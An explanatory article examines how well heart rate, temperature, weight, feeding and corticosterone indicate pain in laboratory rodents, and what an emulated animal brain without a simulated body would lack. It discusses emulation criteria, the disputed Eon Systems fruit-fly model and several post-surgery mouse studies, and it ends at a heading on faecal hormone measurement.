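# Heart rate, stress hormones and other bodily signs of pain in emulated animal brains that have no simulated body

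## What are bodily signs of pain, and what does a brain-only emulation leave out?

Bodily signs of pain are changes in an animal's organs, blood or weight that veterinarians and researchers treat as evidence that the animal is in pain. A rat recovering from surgery may have a faster heartbeat and more corticosterone (the main stress hormone in rats and mice) in its blood, and it may eat less and lose weight. Rats cannot describe their pain, so the people responsible for them use these signs, along with behaviour, to decide whether to give a painkiller or end an experiment.

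A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's internal activity. Nobody has yet emulated the brain of a rat or a mouse. Such an emulation could include every neuron that speeds up the heart but have no heart or blood, so an observer could not measure its pulse or stress hormones, which are usual signs of pain. A living brain also receives constant signals from the heart, gut, glands and immune system. An emulated brain without those organs would not receive these signals, which may contribute to pain itself.

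Whether an emulation could feel anything is a separate dispute. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field, leaves consciousness and ethics aside. The problem of missing signs is how anyone would find out that an emulated mouse was suffering, if it could suffer. This problem becomes practical for anyone who accepts Anders Sandberg's proposal that researchers should treat an emulated animal as though it had the mental life of the original.

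### Nociception, pain and distress

Nociception is the nervous system's detection and processing of harmful stimuli. A nerve ending in the paw responds to heat or a cut, and signals travel to the spinal cord and on to the brain. All of this can happen without felt pain. The National Academies' *Recognition and Alleviation of Pain in Laboratory Animals* gives the example of a person with a completely severed spinal cord. The cord below the injury still processes signals from damaged tissue, but those signals cannot reach the brain, so the person is unlikely to feel pain from the damage.

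The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" that accompanies "actual or potential tissue damage", or that resembles the experience such damage causes. The IASP adopted this wording in 2020, in its first revision of the definition since 1979. UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain* describes the main change as the removal of language that depended on a person's ability to describe what they felt. According to a note attached to the definition, an animal that cannot communicate may still be in pain.

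In another note, IASP warns that nobody can infer pain solely from activity in sensory neurons. A researcher could read the activity of any neuron in an emulated mouse at any moment, which no one can do with a living mouse. Those readings would establish whether nociception was taking place, but inferring pain would require further evidence about what the rest of the brain does with the signal.

Distress is broader than pain. It covers any negative affective state, meaning any state that feels bad to the animal, whether the cause is pain, fear or illness. Laboratory-animal specialists often use a narrower sense. Hawkins, in *Approaches to reducing distress*, uses the word only for an aversive state in which an animal has tried to cope but failed to restore its physical or psychological balance. Stress, on this account, is the disturbance to that balance, and an animal may respond with a burst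 of sympathetic nerve activity or a release of stress hormone and then recover. The broader sense suits an emulation better, because a model without a body has no physical balance to restore.

The narrower usage is still a useful reminder that the bodily signs an emulation lacks don't measure suffering directly. A racing heart and a rise in corticosterone are part of ordinary coping, so neither proves distress. They don't prove pain either. In a note reprinted by PTBB, the Polish pain society, the pain researcher M. Devor points out that blood pressure can change in response to a harmful stimulus when the person feels nothing. Even a measurement that does reflect distress means little without a baseline. The National Academies' *Recognition and Alleviation of Distress in Laboratory Animals* advises anyone judging an animal's condition to know the normal ranges for its species, sex and age.

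### From brain to organ and back

The quickest bodily signs of pain come from the autonomic nervous system, the nerves that regulate the heart, blood vessels, gut and glands. It has two main branches. Sympathetic nerves leave the spinal cord and prepare the body for exertion by speeding up the heart, narrowing blood vessels in the skin and making the core of the adrenal gland release adrenaline. Parasympathetic nerves mostly do the opposite. The vagus, the most important of them for the heart, slows it. Both branches act on the heart at once, so heart rate depends on the balance between them and can change within a beat or two.

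Corticosterone takes minutes to rise. It is the last hormone in a chain called the HPA axis, named after the hypothalamus, the pituitary and the adrenal gland. Neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, release a peptide called corticotropin-releasing hormone (CRH) into the blood vessels that supply the pituitary. The pituitary then releases a second hormone, ACTH, into the general circulation, and ACTH causes the outer layer of the adrenal gland to make corticosterone (cortisol in humans). Corticosterone enters the brain from the blood, where it reduces the activity of the hypothalamic neurons that started the chain and acts on regions involved in memory and fear.

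Cytokines are signalling molecules released mainly by immune cells after injury or infection. Near the wound, they make nerve endings more sensitive. They also affect the brain, partly through the vagus nerve and partly through cells in the walls of the brain's blood vessels. These effects on the brain cause the fever, poor appetite and reluctance to move that are familiar from being ill, and some of the weight loss that worries animal technicians. The brain's own immune cells also make cytokines, so not all of this signalling originates in the body.

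These systems follow the same loop, in which neurons send a command, an organ or gland responds, and feedback from the body signals the change to the brain. When a frightened mouse's sympathetic nerves fire (command), its heart speeds up and its blood pressure rises (organ response), and pressure sensors in the arteries signal the rise to the brainstem (feedback), which adjusts the next command. The HPA axis goes through the same stages but uses hormones in place of most of the nerves. Cytokines fit the loop less well because damaged tissue can start the signal without a command from the brain, though corticosterone later restrains the immune cells that produce cytokines.

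Nearly every bodily marker that laboratories measure is part of the organ response. An implanted transmitter records the heartbeat, a blood test measures the hormone, and scales show how appetite and metabolism have changed the animal's weight over several days. A brain-only emulation removes the organ response and the feedback from it, though the brain's command could remain. Feedback also matters for more than regulation. According to StatPearls (2024), a medical reference work, autonomic and immune variables are among the inputs that interact with nociception to produce pain.

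### What counts as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues take their central distinction, between simulation and emulation, from a 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation produces the same outputs as the original system for the same inputs, but need not reproduce the internal causes. An emulation does so because it implements the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. They give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

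A simulated mouse might limp because a programmer fitted the model to videos of limping mice, in which case the limp is no evidence that it feels anything. An emulated mouse would limp because the circuits that make an injured mouse limp were active in the model. This does not prove that the emulated mouse feels pain, but it removes the most obvious reason to dismiss the limp as evidence of pain.

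How much must a model contain to qualify? Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies the survey, set out a "minimal brain emulation". It must

- cover approximately all the neurons;
- follow an accurate map of the synapses, the connections between neurons;
- represent a diversity of cell types;
- use at least "point neurons", which treat each cell as a single unit without its branching shape;
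- run at the timescale on which neurons fire.

A model that meets this baseline is only a candidate. How faithfully it reproduces the original is a further question, and one for measurement.

The survey's full scale rates how a model represents the brain on seven dimensions: connectivity, share of neurons included, cell types, plasticity (how connections change with experience), accuracy of the individual neuron, neuromodulation and temporal resolution. None of them covers organs, glands or metabolism. The highest grade for share of neurons extends from the whole brain to roughly the whole body, but this would add only the gut's nerve cells, not the rest of the gut. Neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how neurons respond to one another, comes closest to hormones, and its highest grade requires several interacting systems with feedback. However, the minimal criteria on the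 website do not require neuromodulation. Because CRH is a neuromodulatory peptide, a mouse model could qualify as a minimal emulation without representing the first step of the HPA axis.

The thresholds for a "whole" brain leave a similar gap. The survey's PDF requires 90% of the neurons, while the website requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so even the stricter threshold allows 3.5 million to be missing. The hypothalamic neurons that release CRH to the pituitary number a few thousand at most. An emulation could lack all of them and still meet either threshold, so meeting one doesn't show that it could issue the commands that matter for pain and stress.

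Zanichelli and colleagues list hormones among the factors that could prove necessary, and their outline of embodiment includes feeding body-wide signal molecules into the model. They leave open whether an emulation must include the entire body, which experts disagree about.

### Four set-ups

Engineers can give an emulation some parts of a body and leave out others, so asking whether it has a body is too coarse. We distinguish four arrangements.

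| Set-up | Movement and touch | Organ response | Feedback from organs, blood and immune system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain alone | None | None | None |
| Brain with virtual limbs | Yes | None | None |
| Brain with fixed bodily inputs | Optional | None | Constant, whatever the brain does |
| Brain with simulated physiology | Optional | Yes | Changes with the organ response |

When people call a brain model embodied, they usually mean that it has virtual limbs. A physics program calculates how the joints move and what the feet touch, then sends the results back to the brain model as sensation. This can restore much of the animal's behaviour, including possible signs of pain such as guarding a paw, but it doesn't supply a heart or adrenal glands.

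An easier fix is to hold the missing bodily signals at plausible resting values, such as a steady pattern on the sensory fibres of the vagus, a normal body temperature and a constant level of corticosterone. The brain model then runs in roughly the conditions the animal's brain evolved for, but its commands have no effect on these signals. An emulated mouse in terror would still receive the signals of a calm heart. It is unclear whether this is better for the mouse than receiving no signals at all.

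With simulated physiology, a model heart speeds up when the brain commands it to, and the brain receives the effects. The other three arrangements lack this feedback, so they are all brain-only emulations, whether or not they include simulated limbs.

### Worm, fish and fly

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and neuroscientists have about ten complete maps of its wiring. Models of the worm now link its nervous system, body mechanics and surroundings in a closed loop and reproduce basic behaviours. Even so, Zanichelli and colleagues report that recordings with single-cell resolution have covered only about half of the worm's neurons.

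The larval zebrafish has roughly 100,000 neurons. Researchers can record from about 80% of its brain, but they are still proofreading the wiring diagrams. Most models cover particular circuits, such as those that hold the eyes steady or make the fish swim along with a moving scene.

Researchers have made complete maps of the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used one of these maps to build a model that predicts which neurons respond during feeding and grooming. Maps of the brain alone leave out how it connects with the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a newer map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, that traces those connections. This map is a wiring diagram, so someone would still have to build a working model from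 it.

### The Eon Systems fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, seemed to have moved far ahead of all this. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). The accompanying video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust off itself, and eating.

Two days later Eon Systems published a much more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which does not repeat the 91% figure. The brain is the model by Shiu, who now works at Eon, joined to an existing model of the fly's visual system. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published virtual fly with 87 joints. The brain and body models exchange information every 15 milliseconds. Contact with sugar activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the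 antennae. After the brain model updates, the program reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that descend from the fly's brain and turns their activity into simple instructions to go forward, turn, groom or feed. Controllers already trained to imitate real flies carry out the movements.

Critics focused on that last step. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that in a living fly about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord (the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord) turn such instructions into leg movements, and that Eon simulated none of them. A short script that made the fly groom when it met dust and feed when it met sugar would have produced a very similar video. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, argues that a body model that can already walk will hide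 errors in the simulated brain that steers it.

In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington attached a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body, trained an artificial network to translate between the two, and got a fly that walked. A convincing walk is therefore weak evidence that the brain model is right. It is less clear how far the result counts against Eon. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to join its parts. But Eon's own account describes links between brain and body that the team chose by hand, and controllers trained by imitation. Reviewers of *The digital sphinx* noted that Eon's original announcement came with no paper or code to check. They also faulted Brunton's team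 for not testing whether a randomly wired network would have done as well as the worm's.

Shiu himself told The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it an embodied model. That seems right. The model comes close to the criteria for a minimal emulation, since it has nearly all the brain's neurons, their wiring and a spiking timescale, but it treats the cells as near-identical units that differ mainly in whether they excite or inhibit. (Shiu is also an author of the survey that proposed those criteria, whose website discloses his shares in Eon.)

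Nothing in Eon Systems' description suggests that the virtual fly had any physiology. Its body consists of joints, forces and contacts. The company writes that "internal state, plasticity, learning, hormonal changes are largely missing", and adds that hunger and satiety change how a real fly reacts to the same stimulus. The virtual fly eats, but Eon mentions no gut or nutrient level, and the listed inputs don't include injury or painful heat. In the table's terms, this is a brain with virtual limbs. Andregg writes that the company takes the possibility of experience in the fly seriously and wants to give it a rich environment, "not just a test box". Neither of Eon's texts names a measurement that would show whether the fly was better off in a rich environment than in a test box.

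### The mouse

The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, reported in May 2026, two months after Eon's announcement, that scientists expect full emulations of the zebrafish and the fruit fly in three to eight years. It gave no estimate for the mouse. A mouse-scale model needs one or two terabytes of memory, several times what a single processor holds, but the lack of data is a more basic obstacle. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, and the whole brain is 420 to 460 cubic millimetres. Recordings reach about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

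Existing models of the mouse brain cover only some regions. One simulates 230,000 neurons in a column of the visual cortex, but it is unsuited to questions about pain because it leaves out the hypothalamus and brainstem, which send the commands that change heart rate and release corticosterone. No one has yet built an emulated mouse that could be checked for distress, so for now most of the evidence about what one would lack has to come from living animals.

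## How well do heart rate, temperature, weight and feeding reveal pain in rodents?

If heart rate and body weight are poor guides to pain in living mice, an observer loses little when an emulated mouse lacks them. Researchers can test these signs by measuring them in animals that are very likely to be in pain, such as mice that have just had surgery, and checking whether painkillers return the signs to normal.

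Handling a mouse to take its pulse frightens it, which changes the pulse. Researchers avoid this with telemetry, in which an implanted transmitter sends heart rate, temperature and movement data to a receiver under the cage while the animal moves freely.

### A minor operation that left no visible signs

Arras, Rettich and colleagues (2007), in *Assessment of post-laparotomy pain in laboratory mice by telemetric recording*, used telemetry to look for pain too mild for an observer to see. They implanted transmitters in 26 male mice and let the mice recover for eight weeks. They then made a cut of less than half a centimetre in the lower abdomen and tied and severed one of the two sperm ducts. This operation took six or seven minutes under anaesthesia.

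Of the three groups that had surgery, one received no painkiller and the other two received carprofen or flunixin, anti-inflammatory painkillers of the same class as ibuprofen. Three control groups had the anaesthetic and an injection of carprofen, flunixin or salt solution, but no surgery. Each of the six groups had eight animals, for a total of 48 experiments. The study used 26 mice, so many took part more than once, with at least two weeks between experiments.

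The team tried to exclude everything else that might speed up a mouse's heart. Each mouse lived alone, had three days to get used to its cage and three more for baseline readings, and returned to the same cage after the operation. The team operated at the end of the light phase and left the room before the animals' active period began.

In the mice given no painkillers, heart rate stayed above each animal's baseline for 24 hours, and the heartbeat became more regular. These mice ate less for two days and weighed less for three. Their activity stayed about the same, so it doesn't explain the higher heart rate.

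The experimenters also examined each mouse in the ordinary way, by watching it for 20 to 30 seconds before, during and after weighing. They scored its posture, breathing, coat, eyes, wound and movement. No mouse in any group showed any sign of pain. Arras and colleagues attribute this to mice being prey animals, which tend to hide weakness from predators, including people. An emulated mouse with virtual limbs might do the same, since the tendency to hide pain presumably comes from the brain.

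The state of the cages was more informative than the mice themselves. An investigator who did not know which treatment each mouse had received scored sketches of the cages. After 24 hours, six of the eight mice left untreated after surgery had no proper nest, compared with one of eight in each group that had surgery and a painkiller, and none of the controls. Failure to keep separate sleeping and toilet areas was a less reliable sign. At 12 hours, it was seen in six of the untreated mice, but also in four of the eight that had received flunixin without surgery.

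### Calculating heart rate variability

Heart rate variability is the variation in the time between one heartbeat and the next. Even at rest the intervals are uneven, largely because the activity of the vagus nerve rises and falls with breathing. When sympathetic activity dominates, the heart tends to beat faster and more evenly. A common measure is SDNN, the standard deviation of the intervals. For *n* intervals *x*₁ to *x*ₙ with mean *x̄*, the formula is

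SDNN = √[ Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² / (*n* − 1) ]

Suppose five successive intervals last 100, 104, 96, 102 and 98 milliseconds. Their mean is 100 ms, or 600 beats a minute. The deviations from the mean are 0, 4, −4, 2 and −2, and their squares add up to 40, so SDNN is √(40/4) = √10, or about 3.2 ms. Dividing by *n* instead of *n* − 1 would give 2.8 ms, but the choice hardly matters over the 300 or so beats in a 30-second recording, the length Arras and colleagues used.

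A mouse with intervals of 100, 101, 99, 100 and 100 ms has the same heart rate but an SDNN of only 0.7 ms, so variability can change when heart rate does not. But the two measures aren't fully independent. If every interval in the first example became a tenth shorter, SDNN would also fall by a tenth, even though the pattern of the heartbeat stayed the same. Some of the fall in SDNN after surgery may therefore just reflect the faster heart rate. Arras and colleagues also count the mean interval between beats as a measure of variability, but this is heart rate in different units, so it adds no evidence.

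### How strong is the evidence from heart rate?

The main evidence that heart rate is a sign of pain is that surgery raised it and the painkillers carprofen and flunixin brought it back to normal within a day. Anaesthesia without surgery had little effect, so pain is the natural explanation for the rise.

In the first three hours after surgery, heart rate was higher in all three operated groups, including the two given painkillers, so a raised heart rate during that period did not show which mice lacked pain relief. Heart rate in the untreated mice was also raised again between 36 and 48 hours, which fits poorly with the conclusion that their pain lasted one day. The statistical tests compared each group only with its own baseline. A significant change in one group but not in another does not establish that the two groups differ, especially with eight animals in each.

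Carprofen and flunixin also reduce inflammation, which could explain part of the drop in heart rate even if the mice felt nothing. The disturbed nests make pain or discomfort more plausible, but the mice may simply have felt ill.

In an earlier experiment, *Evaluating Postoperative Analgesics in Mice Using Telemetry* (2005), Goecke, Awad and colleagues implanted transmitters in 28 female mice. They later made a half-centimetre cut in the flank, drew out the ovaries for 30 seconds and put them back. Six mice received no painkiller, and their heart rate, blood pressure, weight and food intake did not differ significantly from the day before. However, four mice that had the anaesthetic without surgery had a faster heartbeat for the next six hours.

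Arras and colleagues suggest that new cages may explain the difference. Goecke and colleagues changed the cages at the time of surgery, and a mouse in a fresh cage runs, digs, climbs and marks its territory, all of which raise its heart rate. If this activity had already raised every mouse's heart rate, the effect of pain would be hard to see.

This could explain why mice with and without painkillers looked alike, but not why heart rate didn't rise in the untreated mice. Goecke and colleagues compared each mouse's readings with its own from the previous day, when its cage was already two days old. A new cage should have raised heart rate above that day's level, with or without pain.

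Mice were more active after anaesthesia alone than on the previous day, and so were operated mice that received painkillers. Operated mice that received no painkillers were not, and Goecke and colleagues speculate that a mouse in pain prefers not to move. An animal's heart beats more slowly when it is still, so lack of movement could have cancelled out a rise in heart rate due to pain. However, the painkillers made mice more active even without surgery, so the activity data don't show whether pain kept the untreated mice still.

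The experiments also differed in the sex and strain of the mice, the operation and the time of day. Goecke and colleagues recorded the heartbeat for 10 seconds every five minutes, a third as long as Arras and colleagues did, and did not measure heart rate variability. Their operation may have hurt less. With only six untreated mice, they could easily have missed a small effect.

Wilson, Ripsch and White (2016), in *Impact of Opioid and Nonopioid Drugs on Postsurgical Pain Management*, gave rats salt solution, the anti-inflammatory ketorolac or the opioid buprenorphine for three days after abdominal surgery. Here too, neither heart rate nor activity distinguished the rats on salt solution from those on painkillers during those days. The groups did differ in sensitivity, measured as the force at which the rats pulled away when experimenters pressed filaments against their paws. The average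 force was 75 millinewtons before surgery. A day afterwards it was about 57 in the rats on salt solution and 24 in those on buprenorphine. This test measures a withdrawal response, so it is closer to a measure of nociception than of felt pain.

Wilson and colleagues studied the operation to implant the heart rate transmitter itself, so they had no readings from before surgery. They could not tell whether heart rate had risen, only that painkillers made no clear difference to it.

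A sustained rise in heart rate is some evidence of pain if the mouse is undisturbed and not moving more than usual, but a normal heart rate is weak evidence that the animal is comfortable.

### When painkillers change the signs

A recent study of a more serious operation shows the difficulty of using painkillers as a test. Leitner, Schreiber and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Analgesics in a Murine Bile Duct Ligation Model*, tied off the bile duct in mice, which causes bile to build up and damages the liver. They compared three painkillers dissolved in the drinking water: metamizole (10 mice), the opioid tramadol (10) and carprofen (9). Every mouse also had an injection of carprofen before each operation. The authorities would not permit a group without painkillers, so Leitner and colleagues could rank the drugs against one another but couldn't measure how much pain any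 of them relieved.

The mice began taking the drugs 6 to 11 days before their first operation, so the team could observe their effects in healthy animals. Metamizole and tramadol temporarily reduced body weight. Mice on metamizole drank much less than those on carprofen, and tramadol reduced burrowing and nest building, probably because it is a sedative. An observer could have mistaken any of these changes for signs of pain in a mouse recovering from surgery.

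Leitner and colleagues then implanted the transmitters. On the day of that operation, heart rate was higher and SDNN lower than after three weeks of recovery. Arras and colleagues had seen the same pattern earlier, but this time the mice had received painkillers. The operation was also larger, and on the night after it, seven of nine mice on metamizole drank too little to reach the lowest dose that earlier work had found effective. Mice that felt worse may have drunk less and so received less pain relief.

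After the bile duct operation, heart rate peaked on the first day and had fallen by the fourth, while SDNN stayed low for two weeks. All groups lost weight and did not regain it. Seven in ten of the mice given metamizole or tramadol survived for two weeks, compared with a third of those given carprofen. These animals had a failing liver as well as a wound, so pain may explain little of their low SDNN.

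Even a difference between two groups on different painkillers may not reflect pain. Three weeks after the implantation, when the mice had largely recovered, those on carprofen had a lower SDNN than those on metamizole. Leitner and colleagues attribute this to the drugs' different effects on blood vessels and blood pressure, not to pain. Similarly, in the 2007 experiment, flunixin lowered SDNN at night in mice that had not had surgery.

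Leitner and colleagues conclude that all their measures, including a facial expression score, were sensitive to poor welfare but none was specific to pain. They recommend interpreting an improvement after a painkiller as better welfare in general. That seems right. The same problem limits what anyone could learn by giving a simulated painkiller to an emulated mouse, because a change in the model's activity might be a side effect of the drug.

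### Why temperature can go either way

Arras and colleagues learned almost nothing about pain from body temperature, which rose by at most about 0.5°C. After surgery, mice given carprofen had a raised temperature for longer than mice given no painkiller, and controls that had no surgery also showed small rises. The readings did help rule out a serious infection, which would have caused a clear fever.

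Several processes can raise or lower a rodent's temperature. In a fever, immune signals raise the temperature that the brain defends, so the animal produces and conserves heat until it reaches the new level. Fear acts faster. Picking up a mouse triggers sympathetic activity that produces heat and narrows the blood vessels in the skin, which can warm the animal within minutes by as much as surgery did. A temperature taken after catching a mouse may therefore reflect the handling.

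Severe illness often lowers body temperature. In shock, the circulation can no longer supply the tissues properly, so they produce less heat and the animal cools. Mice cool quickly because they have a large surface for their weight. In the mice studied by Leitner and colleagues, temperature stayed largely stable after the transmitter operation, but it fell after the bile duct operation and did not recover during the two weeks. A falling temperature can therefore mean that an animal is dying, while a mouse in moderate pain may have a normal temperature. An animal going from fever to shock also passes through a normal temperature, and a single reading at that moment would be falsely reassuring.

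Room temperature also affects how much a sick mouse's body temperature falls. Lang, Ndongson-Dongmo and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of ambient temperature on inflammation-induced encephalopathy in endotoxemic mice*, injected mice with a bacterial toxin that causes severe inflammation throughout the body. They kept some mice at 30°C, where a mouse needs no extra effort to stay warm, and others at 26°C. The same dose caused a mild drop in body temperature lasting about 12 hours in the warmer room and a much deeper drop lasting 24 hours in the cooler one.

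Before the toxin injection, both groups had the same body temperature, but the mice in the cooler room, at 26°C, had a faster heart rate because they were already using their sympathetic nerves to keep warm. After the injection, heart rate rose in both groups but stayed high only in the warmer room. An observer tracking only heart rate might have thought the mice in the cooler room were recovering, even though they were colder and had more brain inflammation.

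Laboratories usually keep mice in cooler rooms than either of these. The Arras, Goecke and Leitner teams each kept theirs at about 21°C. The cold probably raised baseline heart rates somewhat in all three experiments, which may have left less room for pain to raise them further.

### Why weight lags behind feeding

A mouse that feels unwell can stop eating at once, but its weight falls only as it uses up its reserves and empties its gut. Weight also recovers later than appetite. Suppose a 40-gram mouse eats too little after surgery and loses 1 gram on the first day and half a gram on the second. On the third day it eats normally, but only enough to cover what it uses. It will stay at 38.5 grams, almost 4% below its starting weight, until it eats more than it needs. Arras and colleagues likewise found that food intake was low for two days and weight for three.

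Weight therefore reflects an animal's condition over the past few days. It can show that the animal has been doing badly, but someone who weighs a mouse on the third day can't tell whether it is still in pain or has recovered and not yet regained the weight. Food intake follows the animal's condition more closely, though most laboratories measure it by weighing the remaining pellets once a day, so they learn of a change up to a day late. They also count food as eaten if a mouse has pulled it out of the hopper and left it.

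Weight loss and reduced feeding have many causes. Nausea, fear, infection and sedation can all stop a mouse from eating. In the experiment by Goecke and colleagues, three doses of buprenorphine reduced food intake and weight in mice that had not had surgery, whereas operated mice without a painkiller ate normally. Anyone judging pain by weight would have concluded that the mice on the painkiller were the ones in pain. They may have felt worse, since opioids can cause nausea, but not because of an untreated wound.

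Water intake is even less useful. Bottles drip, and Arras and colleagues found that anaesthesia made mice thirsty. In their study, the untreated mice drank less than usual and the other groups drank more. This fits with pain suppressing thirst, but Arras and colleagues put little weight on the result.

### Weight loss as a reason to stop an experiment

Despite these problems, researchers often use weight loss to decide whether to kill a laboratory animal. It serves as a humane endpoint, a threshold agreed in advance at which they stop an experiment or kill an animal to limit its suffering. Weight is popular for this purpose because it is easy to measure and two people using the same scales will get the same reading.

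Studies set different limits on how much weight a mouse may lose. Leitner and colleagues killed any mouse that lost more than 25% of its weight, scored more than 15 out of 66 on a list of signs of distress, or had symptoms such as persistent cramps. *Serum cholinesterase as a biomarker for sepsis-associated immunosuppression via Hub gene RORA* (2026) describes a limit of 20%, alongside other criteria such as a body temperature that stays below 35°C. That experiment lasted only 24 hours, which is hardly long enough for a mouse to lose a fifth of its weight, so it had to rely mostly on the other criteria. The results from Lang and colleagues suggest that the same illness could lower a mouse's temperature below 35°C in a cool room but not in a warm one.

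Some researchers set a limit on how fast an animal loses weight. In *Inhibition of TREM1 attenuates myocardial ischemia-reperfusion injury-induced cardiomyocyte pyroptosis* (2026), a study of heart damage in mice, the limit was a loss of more than 15% within 24 hours, together with an inability to eat or drink. How well a weight limit works also depends on how often the animals are weighed. *Integrated NEK7-inflammasome and platelet transcriptomic signature generates mechanistic hypotheses in heart failure* (2026) reports a 20% limit but only weekly weighing. A mouse could cross that limit the day after a weighing and go undetected for six days, unless someone noticed its posture or behaviour during the daily checks.

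No single weight-loss limit for killing sick mice suits every disease. In *Using weight loss to predict outcome and define a humane endpoint* (2024), Brochut, Heinonen and colleagues used records of infected mice to calculate how many more would have died if researchers had killed every animal that reached a given weight loss. Of 336 mice with influenza, a 25% limit would have killed 45 that survived, raising the death rate from 39.6% to 53%. With pneumococcal infection, limits of 15% to 25% would not have changed the death rate, but a 10% limit would have raised it from 54.5% to 61.9%. So mice often recover from influenza after losing a quarter of their weight, while survivors of pneumococcal infection rarely lose even 15%.

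These figures concern survival, and a mouse that survives may still have suffered badly. Killing it at 25% weight loss would have spared it some of that suffering. Whether that justifies killing a mouse that would have survived depends on how bad the illness feels, which the weight records don't measure.

Combining weight with other signs can improve an endpoint. *Exploration of refined humane endpoints for melioidosis in BALB/c mice* (2026) compares 66 possible endpoints for mice with a bacterial infection. It recommends one that requires both a 25% weight loss and an average score of at least 5 for visible signs of illness over 48 hours. The score requirement helps avoid killing mice that are thin but otherwise coping. Even in the study where the alternative endpoints saved the least time, the recommended one would have shortened the animals' illness by a median of 2.5 days.

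Painkillers can also complicate the use of weight loss as a humane endpoint, the point at which researchers kill an animal to limit its suffering. *Increased incidence of weight-loss-associated humane endpoints in rats administered buprenorphine* (2024) compares two slow-release forms of the drug in rats with brain injuries. Researchers killed 17 of 74 rats (23%) on one form mainly because of weight loss, compared with 7 of 61 (11%) on the other. The drug may have caused some rats to reach the endpoint, but the comparison used existing records and had no group without buprenorphine, so something else may explain the difference.

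Olsson, Nicol and colleagues explain in *From Unpleasant to Unbearable* that a European Union directive forbids procedures involving severe pain, suffering or distress that is likely to last and that nobody can relieve, though member states may make exceptions. The directive does not define such suffering by how much weight an animal loses. Olsson and colleagues argue that suffering becomes severe when it dominates an animal's attention and makes normal life impossible. They doubt that simple indicators such as stress hormone levels can identify this point, and suggest looking for apathy, withdrawal and harm that spreads from one function to others, for example when pain disrupts appetite, sleep and social behaviour.

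An emulated mouse without a metabolism can't lose weight, so a rule based only on weight loss would never require an experiment on it to stop, however long its distress lasted. Some of the signs that Olsson and colleagues prefer, such as apathy and withdrawal, don't depend on metabolism in this way.

### Comparing the markers

The table rates each marker for sensitivity (how often it changes when an animal is in pain), delay and specificity (how rarely it changes for other reasons). The ratings are judgements based on a few small experiments, nearly all on pain after surgery.

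| Marker | Sensitivity | Delay | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Moderate: rose after minor surgery in one mouse experiment but not in another | Seconds, but the after-effects of an operation can obscure pain for hours | Low: also changes with movement, fear, cold and drugs |
| Heart rate variability | Moderate: fell after minor surgery, with less evidence than for heart rate | Seconds to minutes, with the same problem after an operation | Low: also changes with illness, drugs and heart rate itself |
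| Temperature | Poor for mild pain | Minutes after handling, hours in illness | Very low: can rise or fall, and depends on the room |
| Food intake | Moderate | Up to a day with daily weighing | Low: also falls with nausea, illness, fear and opioids |
| Body weight | Moderate | A day or more, and it stays low after appetite returns | Low: has the same causes as food intake |

Measuring several markers at once helps rule out some causes other than pain. Arras and colleagues found faster heart rates in mice that were not moving more, so they could exclude exercise as the cause. Infection was also unlikely, because the mice did not have a high temperature. But agreement between markers can mislead, because an infection or a dose of an opioid can change several of them together. Corticosterone, the other bodily marker laboratories rely on most, has similar problems.

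The heart measures would be the most serious loss in an emulation, because a real mouse's heart rate can rise with mild pain that the mouse hides from an observer. The closest substitute in an emulated mouse would be the signals the brain would send to the heart, if the model reproduces them. Weight and temperature matter less because they are mainly useful for detecting serious illness, and a model with no organs cannot have most of the illnesses that change them.

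## What do corticosterone and inflammatory signals reveal?

Corticosterone rises when a rat or mouse is in pain, and also when someone picks the animal up to take its blood. The level in the blood starts to increase about three minutes after a disturbance, peaks after 15 to 30 minutes and usually returns to normal within an hour or two. To measure the level in an undisturbed mouse, a researcher has to open the cage, catch the mouse and draw the blood in under three minutes. A second sample half an hour later would mostly measure the response to the first.

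Researchers can avoid catching the animal by implanting a catheter, a thin tube that lets them draw blood while the animal moves around. But implanting the catheter requires surgery. Mice also have little blood to spare, since a 25-gram mouse has less than 2 millilitres.

Even a calm animal has no single normal level of corticosterone. Rats and mice are active at night, and their corticosterone is lowest around dawn and peaks around the time the lights go out, when it can be several times higher. The adrenal gland also releases the hormone in pulses roughly an hour apart, largely because of a delay in the HPA axis. The gland takes several minutes to respond to ACTH, so corticosterone overshoots before it suppresses the ACTH that drives it. Corticosterone then falls, ACTH recovers and the cycle starts again.

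Suppose a calm rat's corticosterone swings between 20 and 100 nanograms per millilitre over an hour. A single reading of 100 could then mean distress or just the peak of a normal hormone pulse. Averaging over a group of rats reduces this problem, but it doesn't show whether a particular rat is in pain.

### Looking for the hormone in droppings

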